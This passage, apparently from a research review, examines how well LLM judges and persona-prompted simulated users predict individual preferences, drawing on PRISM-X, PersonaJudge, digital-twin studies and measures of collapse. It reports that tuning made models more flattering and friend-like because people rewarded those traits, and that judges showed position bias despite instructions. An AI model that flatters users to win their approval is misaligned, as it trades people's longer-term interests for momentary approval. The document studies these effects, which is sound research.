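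In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) built profiles from posts on the social network Bluesky and used them to personalize answers to real user queries from URS Bench. A language model judged the answers. To test the judge, nine computer science graduate students read the same profiles and made 419 choices between pairs of answers. The judge agreed with the students' majority choice 90% of the time (kappa 0.80). Li and colleagues call the judge a reliable proxy for human preferences over personalized responses, but the students were choosing on behalf of the Bluesky users, who never saw the answers.

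The judge and the raters can agree 90% of the time even if the judge is only 63% accurate. Suppose a profile describes a religious retiree, and most readers would guess that this person picks A. Of 100 real people who fit the profile, 63 pick A. If the judge and the raters both follow the profile, they agree on all 100 cases and are wrong about the same 37 people. Adding raters doesn't help, because they all read the same profile.

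Third-person agreement also depends on how different the two responses are. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a language model wrote the rejected responses to avoid what the user had asked for. The benchmark's judge and human annotators favoured the same response in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The responses in these pairs were easy to tell apart, as the annotators gave the preferred ones an average of 0.97 and the rejected ones 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

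Judges do worse when the error is subtler. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges notice that a response uses personal information badly. Human annotators caught 94.4% of the responses that should have used a personal detail and didn't, while the best model with published results, Kimi K2.5, caught 63.9%. Kimi K2.5 caught more of the responses that used too much personal information (70.0% against the annotators' 56.3%), but it wrongly flagged 26% of the good responses, compared with 5.5% for the annotators.

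### Accuracy depends on which pairs the researchers keep

Suppose that in half of a dataset's pairs, nearly everyone prefers the same response, and a judge gets 90% of these right. In the other half, tastes differ, and the judge gets 55% right. Its accuracy on the whole dataset is 72.5%. The same judge would score 90% if the researchers dropped the contested pairs and 55% if they dropped the easy ones.

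In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human raters guessed which of two chatbots a described user would find more satisfying. They agreed with the model judges in 59.0% of ratings when "About the same" counted as an answer. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 76.3%, and keeping only the pairs on which two model judges agreed with each other raised it further, to 83.2%. All three figures come from the same 350 ratings.

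In their PRISM test, Dong and colleagues left out pairs that the participant had rated within 10 points of each other on the 100-point scale, which makes the task easier. They also left out refusals, which probably makes it harder, because people tend to rate refusals badly and a judge could have got many of those pairs right just by rejecting the refusal. To stop judges from favouring their own writing, they removed responses by the model doing the judging, so each judge faced a slightly different set of pairs.

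Ryan and colleagues later reused Dong and colleagues' prompt on PRISM pairs that had divided five AI judges. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer version of a model that had scored 72.2% in the original test, scored 53.9%. Choosing pairs that divide AI judges removes most of the pairs that such judges find easy, so a low score was close to guaranteed and doesn't mean the earlier result was wrong. It does show that the accuracy of persona-conditioned judges on PRISM can fall well below 70% depending on which pairs are chosen.

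### What does the profile add?

Because the mix of pairs matters so much, an accuracy figure needs a no-persona control on the same pairs. Several studies report one.

| Test | Information about the person | With it | Without it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, PRISM | nine demographic fields | 72.8% | 68.5% | +4.3 |
| Dong and colleagues, OpinionQA | ten fields, including party and ideology | 63.5% | 57.5% | +6.0 |
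| Dong and colleagues, Empathetic Conversation | demographics and personality traits | 59.1% | 49.8% | +9.3 |
| Ryan and colleagues, filtered PRISM, Llama 3.3 70B | demographics | 53.9% | 54.4% | -0.5 |
| He and colleagues, harmlessness | the person's own earlier judgments | 48.0% | 45.2% | +2.8 |
| He and colleagues, helpfulness | the person's own earlier judgments | 51.0% | 49.6% | +1.4 |

The first three rows may compare two different models. Dong and colleagues' caption attributes the comparison to Command R+, but the scores with a persona are the ones they report elsewhere for GPT-4. If the scores without a persona belong to Command R+, the fair comparison is with that model's own scores with a persona, and the gains shrink to 3.5, 4.1 and 4.3 points. Either way, most of the 72.8% score on PRISM does not depend on information about the person.

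The problem is worse when a judge gives a score instead of choosing between two responses. In an experiment in *APM* (2026), a judge rated how well responses were personalized to a given profile. It partly rewarded better writing, scoring a large model's responses 16–30% higher than a small model's even though neither model had received any information about a user.

He and colleagues ran one of the few studies that used somewhat newer models: two versions of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. Their 32 trained annotators chose between A, B and neutral, so guessing gives 33%. The judge saw up to eight of the annotator's earlier judgments, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons, instead of a written persona. The table shows averages over all the set-ups, some of which did worse than the judge without examples. Their recommended set-up, which uses eight judgments with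 reasons, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness.

Some of that gain was personal, since the judge did 2.8 to 4.4 points better with the right annotator's examples than with someone else's. But another baseline, always predicting the annotator's most frequent label, did about as well without a language model. Across set-ups, the judge was 1.9 points below this baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. On items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the judge predicted the annotator's label 36–37% of the time. These cases matter most for personalization, and people who often disagreed with the majority were harder to simulate in general.

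Li and colleagues also tried to predict PRISM choices, using open models released in 2025. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted preferences that were right with the share of real preferences the model found. Qwen3-32B scored 0.701 with no profile and no extra training. After training on labels from simulated users, it scored 0.697 with invented profiles and 0.676 with profiles from Bluesky. Smaller models improved, in one case from 0.548 to 0.695, but the training also taught them the task, so we can't attribute the gain to the profiles. The model that produced the training labels gave the same answer for 87.2% of the pairs whichever kind of profile it received.

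An average gain near zero can also hide gains for some people and losses for others. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open-weight models judge how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. They compared the spread of each model's answers, with and without a profile naming a demographic group, to the ratings of real annotators from that group. For models trained to follow instructions, the profile made little difference on average, but it moved their answers closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. The study tested groups rather than individuals, and its profiles had at most two attributes, so richer personas might do better.

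### Is the information there at all?

All the results so far depend on how well some language model uses a profile. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, took the language model out of the judge's seat. They fitted statistical models to the ratings of 1,396 PRISM participants and tested which facts about a person improved predictions of that person's other choices. Their starting point was a pooled model that knew only about the responses, such as their length, formatting and relevance, which AI system wrote them and where they appeared on the screen. It put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. (This isn't comparable with Dong and colleagues' 72.8%, partly because it includes pairs with nearly equal ratings.)

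Adding people's demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. None of the four methods tested for using the priorities people stated in the PRISM survey produced a detectable gain. The most useful personal information was what people had written about their other conversations, which raised accuracy by 0.13 points. Switching to a better pooled model, which also used no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

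Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests that people's preferences do differ. Participants preferred longer responses on average, but the strength of this preference varied a lot, with a mean of 0.23 on the study's scale and a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If it follows a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter response, other things being equal. These people are hard to identify because, with a median of six conversations per person, estimates of someone's length preference from one half of their conversations were almost unrelated to estimates from the other half.

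These results don't show the limit of what a good judge could do with a PRISM profile, mainly because the statistical models measured responses with a dozen fairly crude features. Unlike word counts, a language model can connect a person's religion to the content of an answer about God. The results do make it less likely that the small gains in the table are due only to weak judges.

They also suggest that a profile should include what the person has asked for in earlier conversations. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later conversations, and people who had asked for more detail gave it more. Their relative priorities among the survey's abstract qualities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave length. Ruth's wish for "short answers I can use at once" is therefore the right sort of detail, but few real users supply one. Chen and colleagues found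 explicit requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, though their rules missed many indirect requests.

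## What happened when people and their simulated copies judged the same models?

The tests described so far reused people's past choices, but for PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues collected new ones. In September 2025, 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants, born in 52 countries, returned to talk with four models they hadn't seen before and judge them. The researchers then ran the same experiment with a simulated copy of each participant, so every human judgement can be compared with a simulated one.

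The share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025, but their preferences for how an AI should behave were fairly stable. When they reread what they had written about this in 2023, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. The old profiles were therefore a reasonable basis for simulating the same people two years later.

### The four models

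All four models were versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct, an open model from Meta.

| Model | What it learned from PRISM choices | What it has about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Base | nothing | nothing |
| Prompted | nothing | a written profile in its prompt |
| Pooled | everyone's choices, with no record of who made them | nothing |
| Per-person | everyone's choices, with a record of who made them | ten learned vectors |

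Each participant got one of four versions of the prompted model, chosen at random. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its profile contained either demographics alone or demographics plus a GPT-4o summary of the person's earlier conversations and choices. The other three models had 8 billion parameters.

The pooled model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of a response y to a request x as

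r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, and β controls how far the two can drift apart. A response has a high reward if training has made it more probable. Training then fits π to the recorded choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, just as it would fit a reward model.

The per-person model bases its response y on the user u as well as the request x, so π(y|x) becomes π(y|x, u). It places ten learned vectors for each user before the request, where they work like extra words that people can't read. Each user's vectors are a weighted blend of a shared set, so someone with few recorded choices can benefit from what the model learned about others.

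Each participant did four rounds of conversation: one about anything they liked, one about their values, one about something controversial, and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each round they typed an opening message, saw a response from each of the four models without knowing which was which, and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four side by side for at least two minutes. At the end they ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay per week for each one.

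### People liked tuning, but gained little from their own data

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with base | Hypothetical weekly payment compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-person | 31.8% | +5.78 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 points | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | -3.61 points | -$0.22 |

The pooled model, which has no information about individuals, achieved three quarters of the per-person model's ratings lead over the base model. The remaining gap of about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale is statistically significant, but people's final rankings showed no clear difference between the two tuned models. Kirk and colleagues suggest that participants may have returned to topics they had raised in 2023. If so, the pooled model could have tailored its answers to those topics, and the per-person vectors would have added little.

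The prompted model did worse than the model with no profile, mostly because its responses were short. Its first responses averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the tuned ones, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. After adjustment for length, the prompted model no longer did worse in choices and rankings, but it still had a small disadvantage in ratings. The per-person model kept a small lead over the base model on all three measures. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and didn't optimize the prompts, so a better model might make better use of a profile.

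Tuning also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend. People favored both traits, even when they compared responses of equal length. The researchers worry that what pleases someone in a two-minute conversation may not be good for them over months.

In a survey after the experiment, participants said which kinds of personalization they would accept. Methods that rely on a person's own ratings or stated wishes scored 74 out of 100 on average, while methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics or chat history scored 53.

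### The simulated copies

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, played every participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their description of their own values, and their statement of how an AI should behave. Kirk and colleagues used it in two ways:

- **Ranking the person's transcripts.** GPT-4o read the four conversations that the participant had held in a round and ranked the models as that participant would.
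- **Holding its own conversations.** GPT-4o received the same topic instruction as the participant, talked with all four models for as many turns as the participant had, and then ranked them.

After leaving out rounds with technical errors, the researchers could compare 1,855 rounds from 497 people.

To compare the groups, the researchers fitted one Plackett-Luce model to the human rankings and another to the simulated ones. Plackett-Luce extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to rankings. Each AI model has a positive number called its worth, and its chance of coming first is its worth divided by the sum of all four worths. The same rule gives the chance of coming second among the remaining three, and so on. They then calculated the correlation between the human and simulated worths. They also compared each person's ranking with their copy's.

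| Comparison | Group correlation | Average Kendall's tau | Favourite correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ranks the person's transcripts | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o holds its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Person's ratings against their own ranking | | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Random ranking | | 0 | 25% |

A Kendall's tau of 0.22 means that the person and the copy put 61% of pairs of models in the same order. A tau of 0.11 means 55.5%, and the self-consistency ceiling of 0.57 means 78.5%. A typical copy therefore predicts its person's ranking poorly, even though the simulated group looks almost exactly like the human group.

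The ceiling is a fair standard when GPT-4o ranks the person's transcripts, but it's too strict when GPT-4o holds its own conversations, because people's ratings and rankings both referred to the same four conversations. A simulated user that had talked about something else was ranking different material, so even one with exactly the person's taste might have ranked the models differently.

### How a group can match when its members don't

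Suppose six people and their simulated copies each name a favourite model.

| Person | Person's favourite | Copy's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Per-person | Pooled |
| Deniz | Pooled | Per-person |
| Amara | Per-person | Base |
| Jonas | Base | Per-person |
| Mei | Pooled | Per-person |
| Luis | Per-person | Pooled |

In both columns, the per-person model gets three votes, the pooled model two and the base model one. The totals match even though every copy picks a different model from the person it simulates. A company could use these simulated votes to decide which model to release to everyone, but not which model to give to Ruth.

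A high correlation across four models is also weak evidence that the group result is right. PRISM-X has two tuned models that people liked and two untuned ones that they liked less, so a simulator can get most of the correlation just by telling tuned models from untuned ones. Compared with the base model, people were 1.7 times as likely to rank the per-person model first, 1.6 times as likely to rank the pooled model first, and 0.8 times as likely to rank the prompted model first. These ratios imply that the per-person model got about 33% of first places, the pooled model 31%, the base model 20% and the prompted model 16%. A simulator that gave the same four shares but swapped the two tuned models with each other, and the two untuned models with each other, would get both close comparisons wrong, but its shares would still have a correlation of 0.91 with the human ones.

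The real simulations made both of these mistakes, but in separate cases. When GPT-4o ranked people's transcripts, it put the pooled model above the per-person one, despite a correlation of 0.99. People only slightly preferred the per-person model, so the error is small, but whether personal data helps was one of the experiment's main questions. In an additional version, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the participant's real opening message and let it continue the conversation. The correlation was 0.95, but the simulation ranked the prompted model above the base model, which people had clearly preferred. A developer who relied on this simulation would have wrongly concluded that adding a profile to the prompt helped.

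The shares also suggest a simple baseline for predicting individuals' rankings. A program that ignored every profile and always answered "per-person, pooled, base, prompted" would pick the right favourite about 33% of the time. Its tau would be about 0.22 if the lower places follow the same odds. This is a rough calculation, and the program would need the group's ranking in advance. GPT-4o did no better than this baseline when it held its own conversations. When it ranked transcripts, it matched the baseline on tau and beat it by about seven percentage points on favourites.

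Even those seven points may not come from the profile. The transcripts include the participant's messages, and people write differently when they enjoy a conversation than when they are annoyed. GPT-4o had the profile in every version of the experiment, so we can't separate the profile's effect from the transcripts' effect.

### Shared tastes and a bias toward whatever comes first

GPT-4o probably recovered the group ranking because it favors many of the same traits as people do. Conversations were more likely to be ranked first if they were longer, more specific or more flattering, and each increase was about the same size for humans and simulated users. The tuned models' responses had more of all three traits, so a judge that favors these traits will rank them highly whichever persona it is given.

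People and simulated users differed much more in how they reacted to the order of the models. The researchers randomized the order, so each position should get 25% of first places if order has no effect.

| Position | People | GPT-4o ranks transcripts | GPT-4o holds its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it was six times as likely to prefer the model listed first as the one listed last, even though it was instructed not to let the order influence its ranking. People mildly favored the last position, on the right of the screen.

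Position bias helps explain why the group result can be good while the individual ones are poor. When the order is random, each model comes first equally often, so position adds noise without favouring any model. If a researcher always listed a new model first, it could win nearly half the time without being any better. Even with a random order, a single ranking for Ruth uses only one order, and position can easily affect it more than anything in her profile. To get a usable label for her, a researcher would have to ask the same question in several orders and combine the answers.

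### The copies held different conversations

Kirk and colleagues also grouped the opening messages by topic and found that the copies chose different subjects from the people they were copying. Simulated users favoured general debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work-life balance. Some topics came up only among people. These included abortion, immigration to the UK and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, which safety-trained models tend not to raise, as well as news events from after GPT-4o's training data ended.

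The simulated users also resembled one another much more than the people did. The researchers measured the distance in meaning between every two users' messages on the same subject. The human and simulated distances hardly overlapped. At some cut-off, the share of pairs closer than the cut-off was more than 90 percentage points higher for simulated users than for people. The gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. The simulated users therefore tested the four models on a narrower set of requests than real people would make.

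GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, scored the style of the users' messages from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering the AI | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the AI as a friend | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Disclosing personal views and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Sounding natural | 7.28 | 2.27 |

Nine in ten human conversations got the lowest possible score for flattery, but simulated users routinely praised and agreed with the AI. They also repeated details from their profiles where a person would have had no reason to mention them. The prompt for GPT-4o probably contributed to this, since it included an instruction to chat naturally "while reflecting" the person's traits and preferences. The naturalness score is less certain than the others because repeated scorings of the same simulated messages didn't agree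 very well.

The models under test, in turn, gave simulated users more flattering, specific and opinionated responses than they gave people. So GPT-4o judged differently from the participants and also judged behaviour that they would rarely have seen.

Conversations with people and with simulated users differed most clearly in how flattery carried over from one message to the next. When people talked to the tuned models, an extra point of flattery from the user predicted 0.15 points more in the model's reply, and an extra point from the model predicted 0.06 points more in the user's next message. With simulated users, an extra point from the model predicted the same 0.06-point increase in the user's next message, but an extra point from the user predicted 0.08 points less in the model's reply. A developer using simulated users to check whether a chatbot and its user make each other more flattering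 would therefore have missed the user's influence on the chatbot.

The low individual accuracy does not seem to come from these odd conversations. Even when the participant's real opening message set the topic, GPT-4o named the right favourite only about 32% of the time.

### Would a newer model do better?

Kirk and colleagues tested a common but "relatively naive" method, in which GPT-4o gets a profile and an instruction to play the person. They don't present their results as the limit of what simulated users can do. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a newer model might well be less sensitive to order and write more natural messages.

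It's less clear that a newer model would predict individuals much better. The best evidence comes from surveys, where researchers build "digital twins" of people from their earlier answers and have the twins answer further questions. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed four such datasets, splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people on average give a policy 60 out of 100 and Ruth gives it 75, her deviation is +15. A prediction has used information about Ruth only if it gets some of that deviation right.

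In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model's predictions. In Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 people who answered more than 500 questions, the average answer scored 75.6 out of 100 and the language model's simulated twins scored 72.7. The twins' predictions explained 5.3% of the variance in how people deviated from the average.

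People's inconsistency accounts for only part of this. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers to estimate that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable. The twins therefore captured about 9% of what a perfect predictor could. Most of the stable variance was specific to particular questions, so a general description of a person gives little information about it. For example, someone might support one policy more than most people do and another less.

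Using a different model didn't help in a related dataset, where the twins answered questions from new studies. With a full profile, GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the variance in deviations, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.2% and 3.4%. Richer profiles helped GPT-4.1 only a little, raising the variance it explained from 0.1% with an empty profile to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers. None of these models is current, and the questions weren't about AI responses, so this is only indirect evidence about how today's best models would do in PRISM-X.

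Ahn and colleagues also found that the profiles contained information the language models didn't use. A simple statistical model, fitted to the same records and to other people's answers to the same question, explained 9.0% in the dataset of new studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. So thin profiles aren't the only problem. Knowing how people with similar records answered the question improves predictions a lot, and a prompted model has to infer those answers from its general training.

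The gap between groups and individuals also appears in daily routines, not just opinions. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compares real and simulated routines on 13 measures. On every one, the simulated population's average was closer to reality than the simulated individuals were.

### Simulators trained on real users

Researchers can train a model on what users actually did instead of instructing a chatbot to play a user. Several projects from 2026 do this, including HumanLM, which Kirk and colleagues cite as an example of a more advanced method than theirs.

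*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that copying someone's wording can miss their point. A model trained to imitate a sarcastic commenter might learn the emojis but get the opinion wrong. HumanLM, built on an open model with 8 billion parameters, first writes down what the person probably believes, wants and feels, along with their values, stance and way of communicating, and then writes the reply. During training, another language model scores these notes and the reply against what the person actually wrote, and the scores serve as the reward.

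HumanLM's replies scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 for matching the content of real ones, on data from 26,000 people that included news comments, book reviews and emails. The best alternative scored 10.4. On conversations with AI assistants, which are closest to our subject, the scores were 6.1 and 5.8. HumanLM had no user profiles for those conversations because the data didn't identify users reliably. In a separate test, 111 people wrote a reply to a Reddit post and then compared it with replies from three simulators. They judged HumanLM's reply the most similar in 41.4% of cases, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the others.

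These results show some progress in predicting what people write, but they don't measure whether HumanLM would pick the AI response a person prefers. The scores also depend on a language model's judgments. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, point to evidence that rewards from such judges can lower the probability a simulator assigns to what people really said.

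Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, 2026) came closer to PRISM-X by using PRISM participants. They rewarded a model for writing messages that a judge couldn't tell from the real user's, given that user's earlier conversations. Human evaluators who saw a real and a simulated message picked the simulated one as real 57% of the time. This addresses the stilted style that Kirk and colleagues found, but the study again tested messages rather than choices, so it doesn't show whether a simulator that sounds like a user would also prefer the same responses.

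Some trained simulators do give judgements. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 130,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's next message and rate the assistant from 1 to 5. The users hadn't left ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated them from the conversations. The researchers then tested the simulators on 909 other conversations that had human ratings.

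| Model size (parameters) | Correlation with people's ratings: prompted | Correlation with people's ratings: trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.244 | 0.384 |
| 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 |
| 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the largest model's gain could be due to chance. The correlations are modest, and they don't isolate individual taste, since some conversations go badly for almost anyone.

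Training the simulators has a larger effect on group results. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared how often an AI agent completed tasks for real and simulated users. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users, but with 82.4–84.4% of simulated users when leading chatbots played them, because the chatbots were too cooperative. With simulators trained to play users, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure, which makes them a better test of how hard users are to help on average.

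Ahn and colleagues compared two digital-twin models before and after training on real people's answers and found that training can make predictions of individual answers worse. The trained twins disagreed with one another more, but not in the ways that the real people did. In the dataset of new studies, training raised the spread of predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the share of variance explained by question-specific predictions about individuals fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. In Twin-2K-500, that share fell from 5.7% to 0.5%.

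Training seems to help most on questions the model was trained on. In a third dataset, a model trained on participants' answers explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations for the studies in its training data and 0.7% for new ones. The second figure is more relevant because preference labels usually concern new responses. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a more encouraging case from psychology. Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, made better predictions for people outside its training data and also carried over to new tasks. However, those participants were making choices in laboratory tasks, not choosing between two chatbot answers.

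None of these projects tested whether a trained simulator can rank four AI models as a particular person would, a task GPT-4o did poorly on in PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues have released the human and simulated data in matched pairs, so other researchers can now run that test.

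## Do simulated users disagree as much as real people do?

A set of simulated users could predict individuals poorly and still be useful for pluralistic alignment, as long as its members disagreed about as often as real people do and over the same things. Many sets don't meet this condition because of collapse, where simulated users with different personas give nearly the same answers. If a thousand simulated users all pick response A, their labels record only one opinion, and a personalized reward model could fit them perfectly without using the users' profiles.

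Real people agree when one response is plainly better, so agreement among simulated users counts as collapse only if they agree more than people do on the same kind of choice. The narrow range of topics in PRISM-X's simulated conversations is a separate problem, since users who discuss only a few topics can still disagree about them.

### Measures of collapse

The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of preference pairs on which the users are not unanimous, but this depends heavily on the number of users. If each user independently picks the more popular response 90% of the time, two users disagree on 18% of pairs, a group of four has some disagreement on 34%, and a group of eight on 57%. Eight simulated users can therefore look more diverse than four real people just because there are more of them.

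The vote share of the most popular answer is less sensitive to group size. With two responses to choose from, it runs from 50% (an even split) to 100% (everyone agrees). When there are more options, researchers often use normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone picks the same option and 1 if the votes are spread evenly. For answers on a numerical scale, they compare the standard deviations of the simulated and human answers.

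Researchers can also test whether the persona or the model determines the labels by having two language models each play both Ruth and Deniz. If the persona does, the two Ruths should agree with each other more than a Ruth and a Deniz played by the same model. If the model does, the Ruth and Deniz it plays should agree more than the two Ruths. This test needs no human data, but without such data it can't show whether the personas shift the answers in the right direction.

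### How much do people disagree?

*Diverging Preferences* gives a good baseline for AI responses. It covers two datasets in which several people judged every pair: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all their preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. On 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.27 and 0.39. (HelpSteer2's original public release leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so a baseline calculated from it would be too low.)

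The researchers also read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed. Verbosity contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in a response in only 14% and 24%. This is a problem for census-style profiles, which rarely mention how long or how neatly formatted a person likes an answer to be.

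In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe preference datasets using four properties, including disagreement between people. They count the pairs on which any users disagree and, separately, the pairs on which at least 30% of users reject the majority's choice. They also consider how stable a person's choices are when a similar question comes up again, and look for minority users, whose choices match the majority's less than half the time.

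The last property is room for personalization, the gap between the accuracy of a pooled reward model, which ignores who the user is, and the consistency of individual users. If the pooled model gets 70% of labels right and people repeat their own choices 85% of the time, a rough ceiling on the gain from personalization is 15 points. A completely collapsed dataset has no room for personalization, because a pooled model can already get every label right.

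Dong and colleagues apply the framework to one human dataset and two synthetic ones.

| Dataset | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% reject the majority's choice | Users' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Synthetic users can evidently disagree too much as well as too little. P-SOUPS gives its users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree on almost everything. Dong and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to real applications. Personal-LLM uses existing reward models as its users and found more disagreement among them than among persona-prompted users. Its users disagree on more pairs than the five people who judged summaries of Reddit posts, but are less often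 deeply split, so much of their disagreement comes from one or two dissenters. They also include at least one clear minority user, who matches the majority only 33% of the time, whereas the human dataset has none.

He and colleagues found in *PERSONAJUDGE* that people who often disagree with the majority are harder to simulate. The correlation between an annotator's rate of disagreement and the judge's accuracy for that annotator was -0.68 for helpfulness and -0.46 for harmlessness. A simulator with this weakness will tend to fail to capture the users who make a population diverse.

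### How a shared default can hide a persona

Both synthetic datasets have perfectly consistent users, but real people sometimes contradict themselves, and a prompted model may do so too. Some disagreement between two users is therefore just noise. An invented example shows how to separate the noise from the effect of the persona. Suppose the log-odds that a simulated user picks response A over response B are

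log(P(A) / P(B)) = d + s × u

Here d is the generator's default preference for A, which all its simulated users share, and s is the strength of the persona. The value of u is +1 for a user whose profile favours A and -1 for one whose profile favours B.

| | Strong default: d = 2, s = 0.5 | Strong persona: d = 0.3, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first user (u = +1) picks A | 0.92 | 0.86 |
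| Chance that the second user (u = -1) picks A | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| How often the two users disagree | 23% | 69% |
| How often two answers from the same user differ (average) | 22% | 30% |
| Disagreement due to the persona | 1 point | 39 points |
| Each user's likeliest answer | A and A | A and B |

With a strong default, the simulated users disagree 23% of the time, but only about one percentage point of that comes from their personas. A single user asked twice would disagree with themselves almost as often. If two users pick A with probabilities p and q, their rate of disagreement equals their average rate of self-disagreement plus (p - q)², and only the (p - q)² part comes from the persona.

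Researchers often keep only each user's most likely answer, for example by setting the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. In the strong-default case, this removes all disagreement, because the persona pushes the second user toward B but not far enough to change the answer. The most likely answers differ only if s is larger than the size of d.

Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. A temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, so the users in the strong-default case would disagree 40% of the time. The part of that disagreement due to the persona would fall slightly, from 1.1 points to 1.0, and all the added disagreement would be noise.

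### Simulated individuals pile onto one answer

Most studies of collapse look at surveys and other tasks rather than preferences between AI responses. The closest result for AI responses is probably Li and colleagues' finding that switching between invented and Bluesky profiles changed few of the labels. The studies below are therefore indirect evidence, though they test the same method of giving a language model a persona and asking what that person would choose.

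Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, created characters from 2,414 real respondents to the World Values Survey in Turkey. In each run, a language model played 40 of these characters one at a time, and each picked a reaction to an everyday scenario. The same model estimated, in a single answer, how the whole population would split. On average, the most popular reaction had a 69% share among the characters but only 36% in the model's estimate. Özkan counted a run as collapsed if the top share among the characters exceeded the top share in the estimate by more than 15 percentage points. Across four scenarios, 17 of the 20 runs collapsed.

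That 85% measures how much the model contradicts itself, not how much the characters differ from real people. Özkan made one comparison with a real outcome, a past national election. The largest party had won 42.6% of the vote, and the simulated individuals gave it 88.0%.

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated choices with human ones. The human data came from 29 preference tests, containing 78 separate choices, that organizations had run on a commercial research platform. In these tests, 2,073 people picked their favourite among several designs, such as app screens or illustrations. GPT-4.1 simulated the participants either one at a time, each with a persona, or in batches of 20, with a summary of the whole audience.

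| | Normalized entropy | Equivalent split between two options | Vote differed significantly from the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 72/28 | |
| Simulated one at a time | 0.28 | 95/5 | 91% of choices |
| Simulated in batches | 0.93 | 65/35 | 44% of choices |

(The splits are only a guide, because the entropies are averages and some tests had more than two options.)

Simulating users separately produced far too little disagreement, and simulating them in a batch produced slightly too much. In a batch, the model's earlier answers are in its context, so it can vary the later ones. More realistic variety doesn't guarantee an accurate overall result, and the batch's favourite design matched the human favourite in only 53% of choices. GPT-5.2, a newer model, matched it in 65%, but Kuric and colleagues found no significant improvement on their other measures of preference.

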